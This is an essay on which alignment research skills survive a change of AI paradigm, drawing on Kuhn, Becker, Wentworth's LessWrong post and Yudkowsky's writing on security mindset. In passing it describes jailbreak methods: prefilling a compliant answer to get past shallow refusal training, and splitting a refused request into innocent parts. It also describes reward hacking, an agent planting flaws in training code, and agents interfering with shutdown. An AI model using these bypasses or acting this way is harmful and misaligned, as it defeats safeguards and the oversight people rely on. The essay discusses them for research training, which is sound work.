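# Which parts of alignment research expertise outlast a change of AI paradigm

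## The distinction and the skills on each side of it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to limit the harm when they do not. Anyone who trains, hires or funds alignment researchers has to decide which skills those researchers need without knowing whether the most dangerous future systems will resemble today's. Expertise in the inner workings of current language models will be valuable if they do, but will lose some of its value if developers switch to another kind of AI. In that case, researchers who design careful experiments or habitually look for ways a system could fail may be more useful.

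*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) follows a common division of the field into forward alignment, which tries to make systems safe through training and design, and backward alignment, which uses monitoring, adversarial testing and governance to limit harm from systems that remain imperfectly aligned. Much of the work on both sides now concerns large language models.

One is the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most of these models. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes on examples. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how much each token should draw on each earlier token and mixes in information accordingly. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the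 parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable.

The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual setup, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developers then train the language model, by trial and error, to write answers that score highly. The language model can learn to exploit any flaw in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers also use rule-based rewards and written "constitutions" of principles, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026).

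### What counts as a change of paradigm

In AI, a paradigm is the dominant way of building systems in a given period. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes the current one, in which developers pretrain large transformers on huge amounts of human-generated data and then tune them in several further stages, after which their parameters no longer change.

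The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a philosopher and historian of science, who meant more by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two uses. Broadly, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. More narrowly, it is a model achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that gives later scientists their puzzles, their methods and their standard for a good solution. Scientists mostly solve puzzles within the paradigm. When serious anomalies accumulate, they lose confidence in it and a rival may replace it. Kuhn held that the old and new science then lack a common measure, and that the new one may fail to explain some things the old one did.

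If the next change in AI were a revolution in Kuhn's full sense, even the supposedly lasting skills might not last, because the standard for good work would change too. But AI paradigms look more like paradigms in engineering. *Paradigms and theory choice in AI*, an essay on the philosophy of design, argues that a scientific paradigm tends to commit its followers to a whole worldview, while a design paradigm commits them only to parts of one, so several can coexist. Car engineers and locomotive engineers, for example, build different machines using much the same physics. On that view, the move from agents that learned through simulated self-play to language models built on transformers was already a paradigm shift, and researchers could still use their statistics and programming after it.

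Changes also vary in size. Genewein and colleagues reserve "paradigm shift" for dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures. They count longer memory and learning after deployment as evolutions of the current paradigm, and they call the effects of true shifts "near impossible" to predict. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, places AI's landmarks on an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. The earlier the next kind of AI branches off this tree, the less of a researcher's current knowledge would stay useful. If it branched off after 2017, knowledge of transformers would still be useful. If it branched off between 2010 and 2017, knowledge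 of deep learning would still be useful, but little that is specific to language models would be.

The same essay gives a rough forecast based on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will, at the median, last another T. In the rule's standard form, the chance that it ends within t years is t/(T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 25%. For deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Over a thirty-year career, the chance of another advance on the scale of the transformer is 77%. These estimates are crude because each rests on a single interval, and the essay also gives a reason the next advance might be delayed, which is that laboratories have little reason to risk a new approach while more computing power still improves the old one. Even so, a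 student entering the field should probably not plan on one paradigm lasting for a whole career.

### General skills and specific knowledge

In economics, Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1994, first published in 1962) separated general training, which raises a worker's productivity in many firms, from specific training, which raises it more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. A machinist who learns the trade in the army can use it in a steel plant, but an astronaut's training has few civilian uses. If AI paradigms take the place of firms, general skills keep their value when the dominant way of building AI changes, while specific knowledge depends on the current way or on one of its tools.

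Becker's worker loses specific training by leaving the firm, so worker and employer can both protect it by staying together, and Becker concluded that they would share its cost. The analogy fails on this point, because a researcher cannot protect paradigm-specific skills by staying put when the paradigm goes out of use.

Five skills are usually counted as general. One is research taste, the judgment that guides open-ended decisions about which problem to take, which experiment to run, and what to conclude. *Research Taste*, a short entry on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place, defines it as an intuition that guides researchers toward productive lines of inquiry. For example, a researcher with a surprising result and one month of computing time uses taste to choose between repeating the result on a larger model and using less computing time to check that it is real.

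Experimental rigor means making results trustworthy by using controls and baselines, making predictions in advance, and testing rival explanations. Suppose a team trains a model on essays about honesty and the model then lies less. Any extra training might have had that effect, so a rigorous team also trains another copy of the original model on the same quantity of essays about gardening. It writes down the difference it expects between the two models before running the experiment.

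Security mindset is the habit of asking how an adversary could make a system fail, and of distrusting safety claims that rest on unexamined assumptions. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a person with this habit splits the request into five innocent-looking ones and tries again.

A threat model is more explicit, stating what harm could occur, through which system and by what steps. For example, an AI agent that writes code for a company could plant a flaw in the software that trains the next model, reviewers could miss it, and the next model could inherit a behavior nobody chose. Each step is a place to put a check. Companies now routinely need this kind of reasoning, because it is hard to choose a test without some account of the harm it should catch. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents that describe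 the tests and precautions a developer intends to adopt as its models become more capable.

Mathematical maturity is enough ease with definitions, proofs and abstraction to learn or build new formal tools. It is useful, for example, in the theory of Universal AI, the endpoint on a continuum of machine intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe fundamental understanding of superintelligence and its limits as "paradigm-agnostic", and recommend it for when nobody can forecast the next paradigm. A researcher who can extend such proofs is working on limits that apply however engineers build the system.

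Knowledge of transformer internals is on the specific side. It includes knowing that attention compares every token with the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and knowing how to read off which earlier words the model drew on. Newer designs such as Mamba avoid this quadratic growth by handling sequences differently, and a specialist in attention patterns would need other methods to study them. Tool knowledge is narrower still, such as knowing the commands of TransformerLens, a software library for recording and editing the activity inside language models.

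The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) covers a good example from RLHF practice, a finding called "shallow safety alignment". Current methods seem mainly to alter the first few tokens of a response, enough to trigger a refusal, and to leave the underlying harmful knowledge intact. Someone with a security mindset will see that an attacker could supply the opening words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The finding concerns systems that write one token after another, so it would not carry over to a future system that did not write in tokens, but that person would still know to ask where the protection sits and who can get around it.

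Becker noted that much training is neither completely general nor completely specific, and treated such training as the sum of a general part and a specific part. Alignment expertise also needs to be divided, but into more than two parts. The table sorts it by what would have to change for it to lose its value.

| Level | Loses most of its value when | What belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | Developers replace or rewrite the tool | Commands of TransformerLens; the quirks of one model |
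| Transformers | Another architecture takes over | Reading attention patterns; the first-tokens finding about safety training |
| Any trained network | Developers stop building AI by tuning large networks on data | Most RLHF practice; the general methods of mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behavior by its internal computations); research taste, provisionally |
| Any artificial agent | AI systems no longer act toward goals | Threat-model reasoning about AI; security mindset; the concept of reward hacking |
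| Any science | Practically never | Experimental rigor; mathematical maturity |

Some of these placements are easy to dispute. Security mindset is equally useful in ordinary computer security, which doesn't require artificial agents. RLHF practice belongs in several rows, because it ranges from the settings that suit one model to the lesson that a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want. Research taste is the hardest to place. Its definition mentions no technology, which suggests the bottom row, but today's alignment researchers acquired theirs largely by watching experiments on trained networks succeed and fail. The table therefore puts it in the row for networks, but a reader who thinks taste is mostly clear reasoning would have reason to move it down.

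### The "paradigmatic gap"

In a 2018 essay, a researcher just back from a workshop on AI safety gave an early description of this worry and called it the "paradigmatic gap". Safety researchers often justified their work on supervising reward-based learning, preventing side effects and keeping systems under control by saying that solutions found now would still help when far more powerful systems arrived. The researcher objected that this assumes the powerful systems will be of the same kind as existing ones.

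The historical example was the city horse. New York had more than a hundred thousand horses in the 1890s. Their manure drew flies that spread typhoid, and rain carried it into ground-floor apartments. Sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, carters hauled the manure to designated blocks, and factories turned carcasses into glue. Motor vehicles then replaced the horses, which ended both these problems and the work of managing them. But motor vehicles also brought exhaust fumes and drunk driving, new problems that in the author's view no technologist of the horse era could have foreseen.

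The essay distinguishes two effects of a change of paradigm. It can make a safety problem irrelevant, as the change from horses to cars did with manure, or it can leave the problem in place and make the solutions irrelevant. Pedestrians feared collisions before and after cars, but nothing that restrained a runaway horse resembles an airbag. As a test, the author listed features of machine learning that might disappear, including the separation of training from deployment, reinforcement learning, fixed menus of discrete actions, and learning by gradients (small parameter changes in whatever direction reduces error). A worthwhile safety question or solution should hold up with or without each feature.

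At a conference session later that year, Jan Leike, a safety researcher, and a colleague scored each feature on the list from 1 to 10, once for how heavily safety work relied on it and once for how likely it was to hold for general AI. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, the write-up of the session, presents the scores as quick intuitive judgments. The two relied strongly on reinforcement learning and would have been very surprised if general AI fell outside it. Discrete actions were the only feature they relied on strongly but did not strongly expect to last. They also responded to the horse analogy. Brakes, stop lights and seat belts would have made sense for carriages and would have carried over to cars, and a planner who imagined extremely fast horses could have come up with highways closed to pedestrians.

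Eight years later the evidence is mixed, but on the whole it favors Leike and his colleague. Reinforcement learning has lasted. Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages, often built from synthetic reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Discrete actions have lasted too, since a language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. Two other features now hold less consistently. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), adaptation now extends past deployment, and researchers update models by merging them or evolving their prompts as well as by gradients. The list did not include pretraining on enormous quantities of human text, the change that did most to reshape the field.

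Safety problems have lasted longer than the methods used to study them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda back to five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from training. All five predate the transformer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still divides the building of trustworthy systems into specification, design and verification, none of which depends on an architecture. Researchers who built miniature simulated worlds for testing agents in 2018 had to learn new skills, but those who understood reward hacking encountered it again in language models. This evidence comes from only one shift, though, and a mild one, because neural networks,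 gradients and reinforcement learning all remained in use. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* is partly an attempt to prepare for a larger shift by working out how less fashionable paradigms would change the safety problems.

The 2018 essay was about research results, but people, unlike results, can adapt. Sweepers lost their trade when horses left the streets, while a physician who could trace a typhoid outbreak still had patients. People disagree about how many alignment researchers are in the physician's position. Part of the dispute is about transfer, the use of a skill learned in one setting to perform better in another. Rigor or taste may sound general but work poorly outside the field where a person acquired it.

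The value of paradigm-specific knowledge also depends on how long it takes to learn. If an able newcomer can learn a new architecture in a few months, such knowledge affects this year's output but hardly matters to a career. If it takes several years, and dangerous systems follow soon after the shift, the people who already know the new paradigm will do most of the useful work. AI systems also now do some of the research themselves. A skill that they come to perform cheaply will no longer set one researcher apart from another, even if it would have stayed useful through every change of paradigm.

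## The view that general technical ability decides

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, John Wentworth argued that the hardest problems in alignment demand roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, and that the field mostly recruits people who lack it. Wentworth works on the theory of agents, meaning systems that act toward goals. If he is right, a researcher's progress depends on broad knowledge of mathematics and science, and much less on knowing the current kind of AI well.

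Wentworth had hoped that alignment would settle on a paradigm in something like Kuhn's sense. He now thinks it has settled on the problems that are easy to work on, and that most researchers neglect the ones that humanity's survival may depend on. He calls this streetlighting, after the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

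Wentworth takes that diagnosis as given, links to longer arguments for it, and apologizes to the researchers he is treating unfairly. The rest of his argument depends on knowing which problems are the hard ones, and the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa objected in a comment that theorists themselves disagree about this. Kwa's example was Paul Christiano, who answered Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of the central difficulties with 27 points of disagreement. A theorist who spends years on the wrong problem wastes as much effort as someone who works on easy problems instead of hard ones, and Kwa guessed that theorists had made this mistake about as often.

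### How researchers end up on easy problems

Wentworth offers two models. The first is about selection, and he illustrates it with two invented newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see whether Bob has results, but they can hardly measure how those results affect humanity's chances. Across a whole field, this process leaves most people working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the important ones. Wentworth notes that the easy problems could still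 turn out to be the right ones under this model.

He thinks companies select in a similar way. If the head of an AI company consults two safety thinkers, one whose views rule out a race to build powerful AI and one whose views might permit it, the head will tend to adopt the second thinker's views as official policy.

Wentworth's second model describes how an individual researcher avoids a hard problem. Carol studies the same problem as Alice and notices that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People would then see no sign of failure and could not learn from it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching away. Carol justifies it afterward, and may say that her work makes useful progress at the margin, or that it will help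 with near-term AI systems that can then solve the rest. If someone argues her out of one justification, Wentworth expects her to find another. His *Principles for Alignment Agency Projects* (2022) made a similar complaint about researchers who look for clever ways to avoid doing hard things.

The evidence for flinching is thin. Wentworth cites a workshop on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where participants tried to work out a level's whole solution in advance. He reports that they very often added an assumption that made the level easier, then declared the level impossible without it. Under the post, one commenter doubted that researchers flinch, since the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. Another replied that colleagues used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living. Someone who teaches problem-solving reported deliberately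 getting students stuck. The students go quiet, and that seems to be when they really think, so an observer could easily mistake hard thought for a flinch, or the reverse.

Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. He writes that effective altruism student clubs have been the main route into alignment, and that they attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. A commenter with figures from MATS, a mentoring program that brings many newcomers into the field, called this quite wrong. Undergraduates made up only about 20% of participants in roughly the last four programs, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers organization 80,000 Hours. These figures count against Wentworth's account of where recruits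 come from, but they don't show how much mathematics the recruits know.

Kwa returned to the post in early 2026, when LessWrong's users reviewed the best posts of 2024, and voted −4 on it. In his review, which *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* lists among the interesting ones, he repeats that Wentworth got the trainees' technical background wrong. He also defends their choice of problems, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that solving a core problem would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that one researcher has a one in a thousand chance of solving it. The expected gain is 0.01 points. An easier problem worth 1 point, with a one in twenty chance of success, has an expected gain of 0.05 points, five times as much.

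Wentworth would reject the 1 point. He holds that Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck. If leaving the core problem unsolved always leads to catastrophe, solving the easier problem has no value, however often people do it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether partial measures reduce the risk. A researcher who thinks they do has good reason to work on the easier problem, even with a physicist's training.

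### What physics training is supposed to supply

*The Field of AI Alignment* proposes finding people who can see a way to make progress on the hard problems, because they neither flinch away from those problems nor drop out. In Wentworth's experience, physicists are the clearest case. Once they understand the hard parts of alignment, they tend to see ways in immediately. His example is the crowd at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. The degree itself doesn't matter to him, and he has only an undergraduate one. But he says a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not give comparable general skill. One commenter replied by asking about mathematics.

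The argument breaks into six premises, and only two of them rest mainly on things Wentworth has seen.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Most researchers avoid the hardest problems | Wentworth assumes it; others dispute which problems are hardest |
| Funding and visible progress keep people on tractable work | Conjecture, told through invented characters |
| People turn away when they see no way to begin | Conjecture about private thoughts, with a workshop and some anecdotes behind it |
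| Physicists often do see a way to begin | Observation, but Wentworth gives no count |
| Broad technical knowledge makes the difference | Conjecture |
| Only years of study supply that knowledge | Observation from his own attempts to train people, extended to everyone |

A commenter called aysja understandably read the fifth premise as a claim about intelligence, and objected that the hard parts of alignment are not difficult in the way physics is. In aysja's view, work without an established paradigm needs people who can invent concepts, judge for themselves what makes sense, and stay confused for years without publishable results. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory.

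Wentworth replied that he did consider raw intelligence necessary, but had picked physicists mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. He explained that people usually get started on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and borrowing the tools that worked there. Physicists, for example, know how a few quantities such as temperature and pressure can summarize a gas of countless molecules. That gives them a starting point on the question of which summaries of the world a mind will keep. This question is central to Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds will converge on many of the same concepts. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts research in this area at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

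On this view, what lasts is more a set of tools than a talent, and acquiring it is what Becker would have called very general training. When another commenter asked whether a doctorate also teaches unspoken skills that self-study would miss, Wentworth answered that broad knowledge is the main requirement and that people could in principle get most of it from textbooks, though many lose motivation. He suggested practicing on interesting unsolved problems, preferably outside AI.

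Others disagreed about what is scarce. One commenter, who had left the field, wrote that many science and engineering degrees teach technical fluency, and that critical thinking matters more for avoiding problems chosen only because they are easy to study and for not deferring to other people's opinions. That skill is closer to security mindset than to mathematics. Wentworth's point about analogy partly answers the commenter, because a skeptic can see that everyone else is working on the wrong problem and still not know how to start on the right one.

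The claim about physicists also has a problem that follows from the selection model. A theory conference attracts people who already see something to do in theory, and physicists who looked at alignment and found nothing to do did not attend. One commenter, a doctoral student in field theory who had followed LessWrong for years and wanted to help, said they had no concrete ideas for research. This is only one person, who perhaps had not yet met the core problems in detail. Another commenter asked whether anyone has put physics postdocs to work on these problems to see how they do. Until someone does, the claim that physicists' ability transfers is a guess based on people who were already inclined toward alignment theory.

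### A theorem that does not mention architecture

Mathematical maturity is especially valuable in the theory of agents. A researcher who doesn't know what the agent will be made of can't run experiments on it, so they have to reason from definitions. A typical tool is a coherence theorem, which starts from a condition on behavior, such as never making a series of trades that guarantees a loss, and derives something about the agent's preferences.

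In the simplest version, an agent prefers a plane ticket to Rome over one to Oslo, Oslo over Kyoto, and Kyoto over Rome, and will pay €1 to exchange a ticket for one it prefers. If it starts with the Kyoto ticket, it pays €1 for Oslo, €1 for Rome and €1 for Kyoto, ending with its original ticket and €3 less. The seller can keep repeating this. An agent can avoid the trap only if its preferences don't run in a circle. The argument depends only on the agent's preferences, so it applies whether the agent is a transformer, a list of hand-written rules or a person.

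People are tempted to go further and conclude that an agent nobody can exploit must rank all outcomes on a single scale, as if it were maximizing a number. That would be bad for AI safety, because such an agent would usually prefer being switched off on Monday to being switched off on Friday, or the reverse, and so would have a reason to interfere with the switch.

A mathematically mature reader asks whether preferences that contain no circle can always be represented on a single scale. A small counterexample shows that they can't. Suppose an agent prefers Rome with €100 of spending money to Rome alone, and has no preference between Kyoto and either of these. Its preferences contain no circle, but a single scale would have to give Kyoto the same number as both Rome options, and those two numbers differ. The agent's lack of preference is also not indifference, because if it valued Kyoto and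 Rome alone equally, an extra €100 would tip it toward Rome.

A seller could try to exploit this agent by trading it Kyoto for Rome with the €100, then plain Rome for Kyoto, which would leave it €100 poorer. The agent can prevent this by never accepting anything it ranks below something it has already given up. It would then refuse the second trade, because it ranks plain Rome below Rome with the €100. The rule never leaves it stuck, because it can always keep what it has. So an agent can avoid certain losses without ranking all its options on a single scale.

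This is useful to a designer because the theorem does not rule out an AI that prefers more finished work to less for any given shutdown time but has no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one. Such an agent would have less reason to protect itself from being switched off. The proof also shows that the rule requires memory. If an operator clears the agent's memory between trades, the agent can no longer tell what it has given up, and the seller gets the €100 after all.

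This reasoning would still hold if developers abandoned neural networks. But nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular AI has preferences of this kind, or whether training would preserve them. To find out, a researcher needs knowledge of the system, and that knowledge depends on the paradigm. AI systems can now prove theorems, but someone still has to judge whether a theorem's assumptions fit a particular machine.

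Critics of agent theory say that its assumptions are often unrealistic. One called it "a castle in the clouds" because some of it gives the agent unlimited computing power or draws a strict boundary between the agent's decisions and the outside world. This critic thought alignment became serious when researchers began experimenting on real models. A defender answered that every technical field uses such idealizations. For instance, the proof that neural networks can approximate practically any function puts no limit on their size. Another commenter quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who argued in 2017 that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. LeCun's examples are a problem for anyone who wants the theory first, but they are less reassuring if the first version of the invention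 has to be safe.

Institutions outside this circle also want mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, calls for early indicators of failure, new algorithms and impossibility results (proofs that no method of a certain kind can work). Most of this work would stay useful for as long as AI systems learn from data, which is longer than transformers are likely to last but not as long as the ticket argument would hold.

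### Whether today's work survives the next paradigm

In a long exchange about the next change of paradigm under the post, one commenter argued that many fields have no single central problem. Deep learning, for example, advances through better data, optimizers and architectures, and researchers can improve most of these separately. Even a large change such as Mamba can keep most components of earlier designs. The commenter granted that a paradigm shift can wipe out earlier work, but did not think it obvious that one would happen in AI safety before AI systems outperform human researchers at everything.

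Wentworth answered that a shift is certain to come before superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He expected the commenter to care more about whether it comes before or after AI takes over most of the research. But he thought people need to understand what lies beyond the current paradigm in either case. An AI assistant could produce alignment research that looks fine on a quick read but fails on the next kind of system, and only someone with that understanding would notice.

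The commenter still disagreed, arguing that people could evaluate an AI researcher by its judgment and honesty on other matters, and that careful work within the current paradigm might cut the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%. Wentworth conceded that a developer might try to push today's methods all the way by refusing every new paradigm, but he thought this very unlikely and wasn't sure it would work even in principle.

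This exchange matters more for careers than the argument about physicists. If AI systems take over research before the next paradigm shift, detailed knowledge of transformers won't have time to lose its value, and a researcher who spent those years on textbooks will have started contributing late. If Wentworth's reply is correct, general ability stays valuable even then, because people need it to check what the AI systems produce. Its value then depends on whether people can check such research at all, and neither side had evidence on that.

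Wentworth does not dismiss all work on current models. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, compared him to the older language specialists who insisted that neural networks were no progress toward real understanding and turned out to be largely wrong. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this second point but said that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. He proposed judging a piece of work by whether it will still be relevant once the rest of the problem is solved and several other things have changed unpredictably. Gao suggested that interpretability might pass this test, and Wentworth largely agreed. He said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times more time than it seems to have.

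### Restatements since 2025

*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly statement of strategy, keeps the same order of work. Researchers should first clear up their basic confusions about agency and abstraction, enough to do interpretability that works and carries over to new systems. They would then look among an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's own search process toward it. General theory comes first, but completing the plan also requires someone who knows how to interpret the internals of whatever AI exists at the time.

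The 2026 reviews were mixed. One reviewer dismissed the post as armchair psychology about opponents and found "recruit smarter people" an uninteresting solution. Another gave it +4 for its account of flinching and of recruitment, but questioned whether alignment should be seen as a field that exists to solve one given problem. That reviewer thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste could do great work without aiming at the problem directly, which would make taste the deciding skill instead of technical breadth.

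The pessimistic version of this view goes further than Wentworth's. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, from November 2025, opens by advising most people who want to attempt the central problem not to. It argues that the problem is so hard that raising human intelligence would be a better investment, and that stopping research toward more capable AI is more important still. The guide is also critical of some of the theory that might attract Wentworth's physicists and, according to a comment beneath it, likens part of that work to "mathematicians screwing around".

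## The view that security mindset and threat-model reasoning last

Wentworth looks for people who know a lot of mathematics and science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shares his pessimism about alignment, puts more weight on security mindset and thinks that even brilliant people often lack it. Security mindset comes from computer security, where it has stayed useful through several generations of machines, and its defenders expect it to apply to any AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Threat-model reasoning applies it to a specific harm, so it also requires facts about a particular system.

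### Noticing that something can fail

The usual starting point is cryptographer Bruce Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*. Schneier recalled opening a children's ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

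Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He praised a University of Washington course whose students practiced by reviewing the security of everyday things such as pill boxes and traffic lights. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered who else could do the same. Readers might dispute her analysis of the dealership's liability or insurance, but Schneier counted those questions as domain expertise and noticing the weakness as the security mindset. He thought the mindset was far harder to teach than cryptography or software security, so if he was right, the general skill is also the scarce one.

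Several engineers replied under the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. One commenter answered that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building. A security professional has to consider failures that somebody is looking for. An AI system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal is closer to the security professional's case, even if nobody intends any harm.

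### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

In 2017 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote two fictional dialogues about security mindset. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional, Coral, explains to a philanthropist, Amber, why testing is not enough. Suppose a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 10^2,400, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A tester who had tried a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27, with a chance below 1 in 10^2,273 of hitting a bad one. An attacker who understands the program may still be able to find one. Coral adds that the search matters more than the adversary, because any strong process that selects for unusual states can push a system into conditions its designers never pictured.

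Coral then divides security mindset into two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper skill is asking which assumptions the system's safety depends on and redesigning the system to need fewer of them.

Her example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. He could then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven. If an attacker had an independent one in ten chance of finding each key, the attacker would find all seven only once in ten million tries. But the chances are not independent, because a bug that lets an attacker read the whole disk would expose every key. If there is a 5% chance of such a bug, the risk is at least 5% however many keys the programmer hides there.

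Someone with the deeper skill stores no passwords. The computer runs each password through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse, and keeps only the output. When a user logs in, the computer applies the function to what the user typed and compares the result with the stored output. An attacker who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords, so the designer no longer has to assume that the file is unreadable. Some assumptions remain, for instance that the function is hard to reverse and that users choose passwords nobody can guess, so Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defense.

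Asked how to learn this, Coral tentatively suggests writing down the reasons for believing that the system is secure, checking that the list includes every factual assumption, and then asking whether you believe each one. The entries should be plain claims about the world. A cryptographer can examine the claim that "nobody can reverse this function with existing computers", but "the login system keeps attackers out" only restates the hope that the system is secure.

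Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI. He once discussed how to stop an AI from improving itself too far overnight, while nobody was watching, with someone who thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess the speed. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a fixed amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked what had happened. He also preferred an AI that uses only the methods its operators have approved to one that avoids only the methods they have forbidden. Neither rule is tied to a particular architecture, but applying them requires knowing how to measure improvement inside the actual system and what counts as one of its "methods".

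*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel, deals more directly with new kinds of technology. Amber has invested in a company building flying drones to buy and sell goods, and its head plans to think about security once a prototype works. Coral says that on a familiar kind of system, a smart ordinary paranoid can look up standard precautions and use software that professionals have already checked, but that a new system has no standard precautions, so only security mindset is enough. This is probably the best reason to expect security mindset to become more valuable when the AI paradigm changes, since a change makes many of the old checklists obsolete.

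Coral also says that the skill is distinct from both general intelligence and programming ability, which would make Wentworth's physicists a doubtful source of it. As evidence, she points to how much of the internet is insecure and to wealthy websites that reject long, strong passwords for lacking a punctuation mark. A commenter who had worked in fraud prevention offered another explanation. Firms lose a small and fairly steady sum to fraud each year, so spending much more on prevention could be a mistake. That reasoning suits a bank, which can reimburse its customers, but not a system whose first serious failure nobody can undo. People disagree about whether advanced AI is such a system.

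Coral may also be too pessimistic about teaching the skill, though the evidence here is one anecdote. Another commenter described a medical equipment company that moved a loyal manager from software development into security. After some years of training courses, hacker conferences and work with consultants, the manager could judge the consultants' work and hire real specialists.

### Why the habit might fit any powerful optimizer

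On this view, making any complex system robust under strong optimization, whether from outside or within, requires a security mindset. A search for the best way to reach a goal tends toward extreme cases, where a rule that worked in ordinary conditions is most likely to break. In *AI safety mindset*, last revised in 2017, Yudkowsky argued that the mindset applies even when designers succeed in never creating an adversary, because configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it doesn't become hostile strains their abilities much as defending against a clever attacker does.

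Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which uses computer security as one of several comparisons for the difficulty of alignment. *Resources for Chapter 10*, the book's online supplement, defines the problem as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe, and attributes the difficulty to basic features of the problem. If that is correct, an understanding of those features will outlast a change of paradigm.

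The conclusion in the book's title is less general than the reasoning behind it. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post, treats the title as a claim only about superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and in roughly today's circumstances. The claim would need a new argument for very different techniques. Critics also want more evidence about real systems. In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book relies on vague theory and long parables. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are not neutral, since their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. But a reviewer for Lawfare also found the central thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

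### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks that intuitions from computer security, such as the expectation that small changes are dangerous, are a poor guide to machine learning. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) lists changes that people can make to a neural network but not to a secure system. Swapping two neighboring layers of a transformer does little damage. Researchers can record how a model's parameters changed when it learned a task, then add that change to another copy to combine abilities. Doubling a model's size usually makes it better. By contrast, swapping two steps in a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense, and may open a serious security hole that the programmer doesn't notice.

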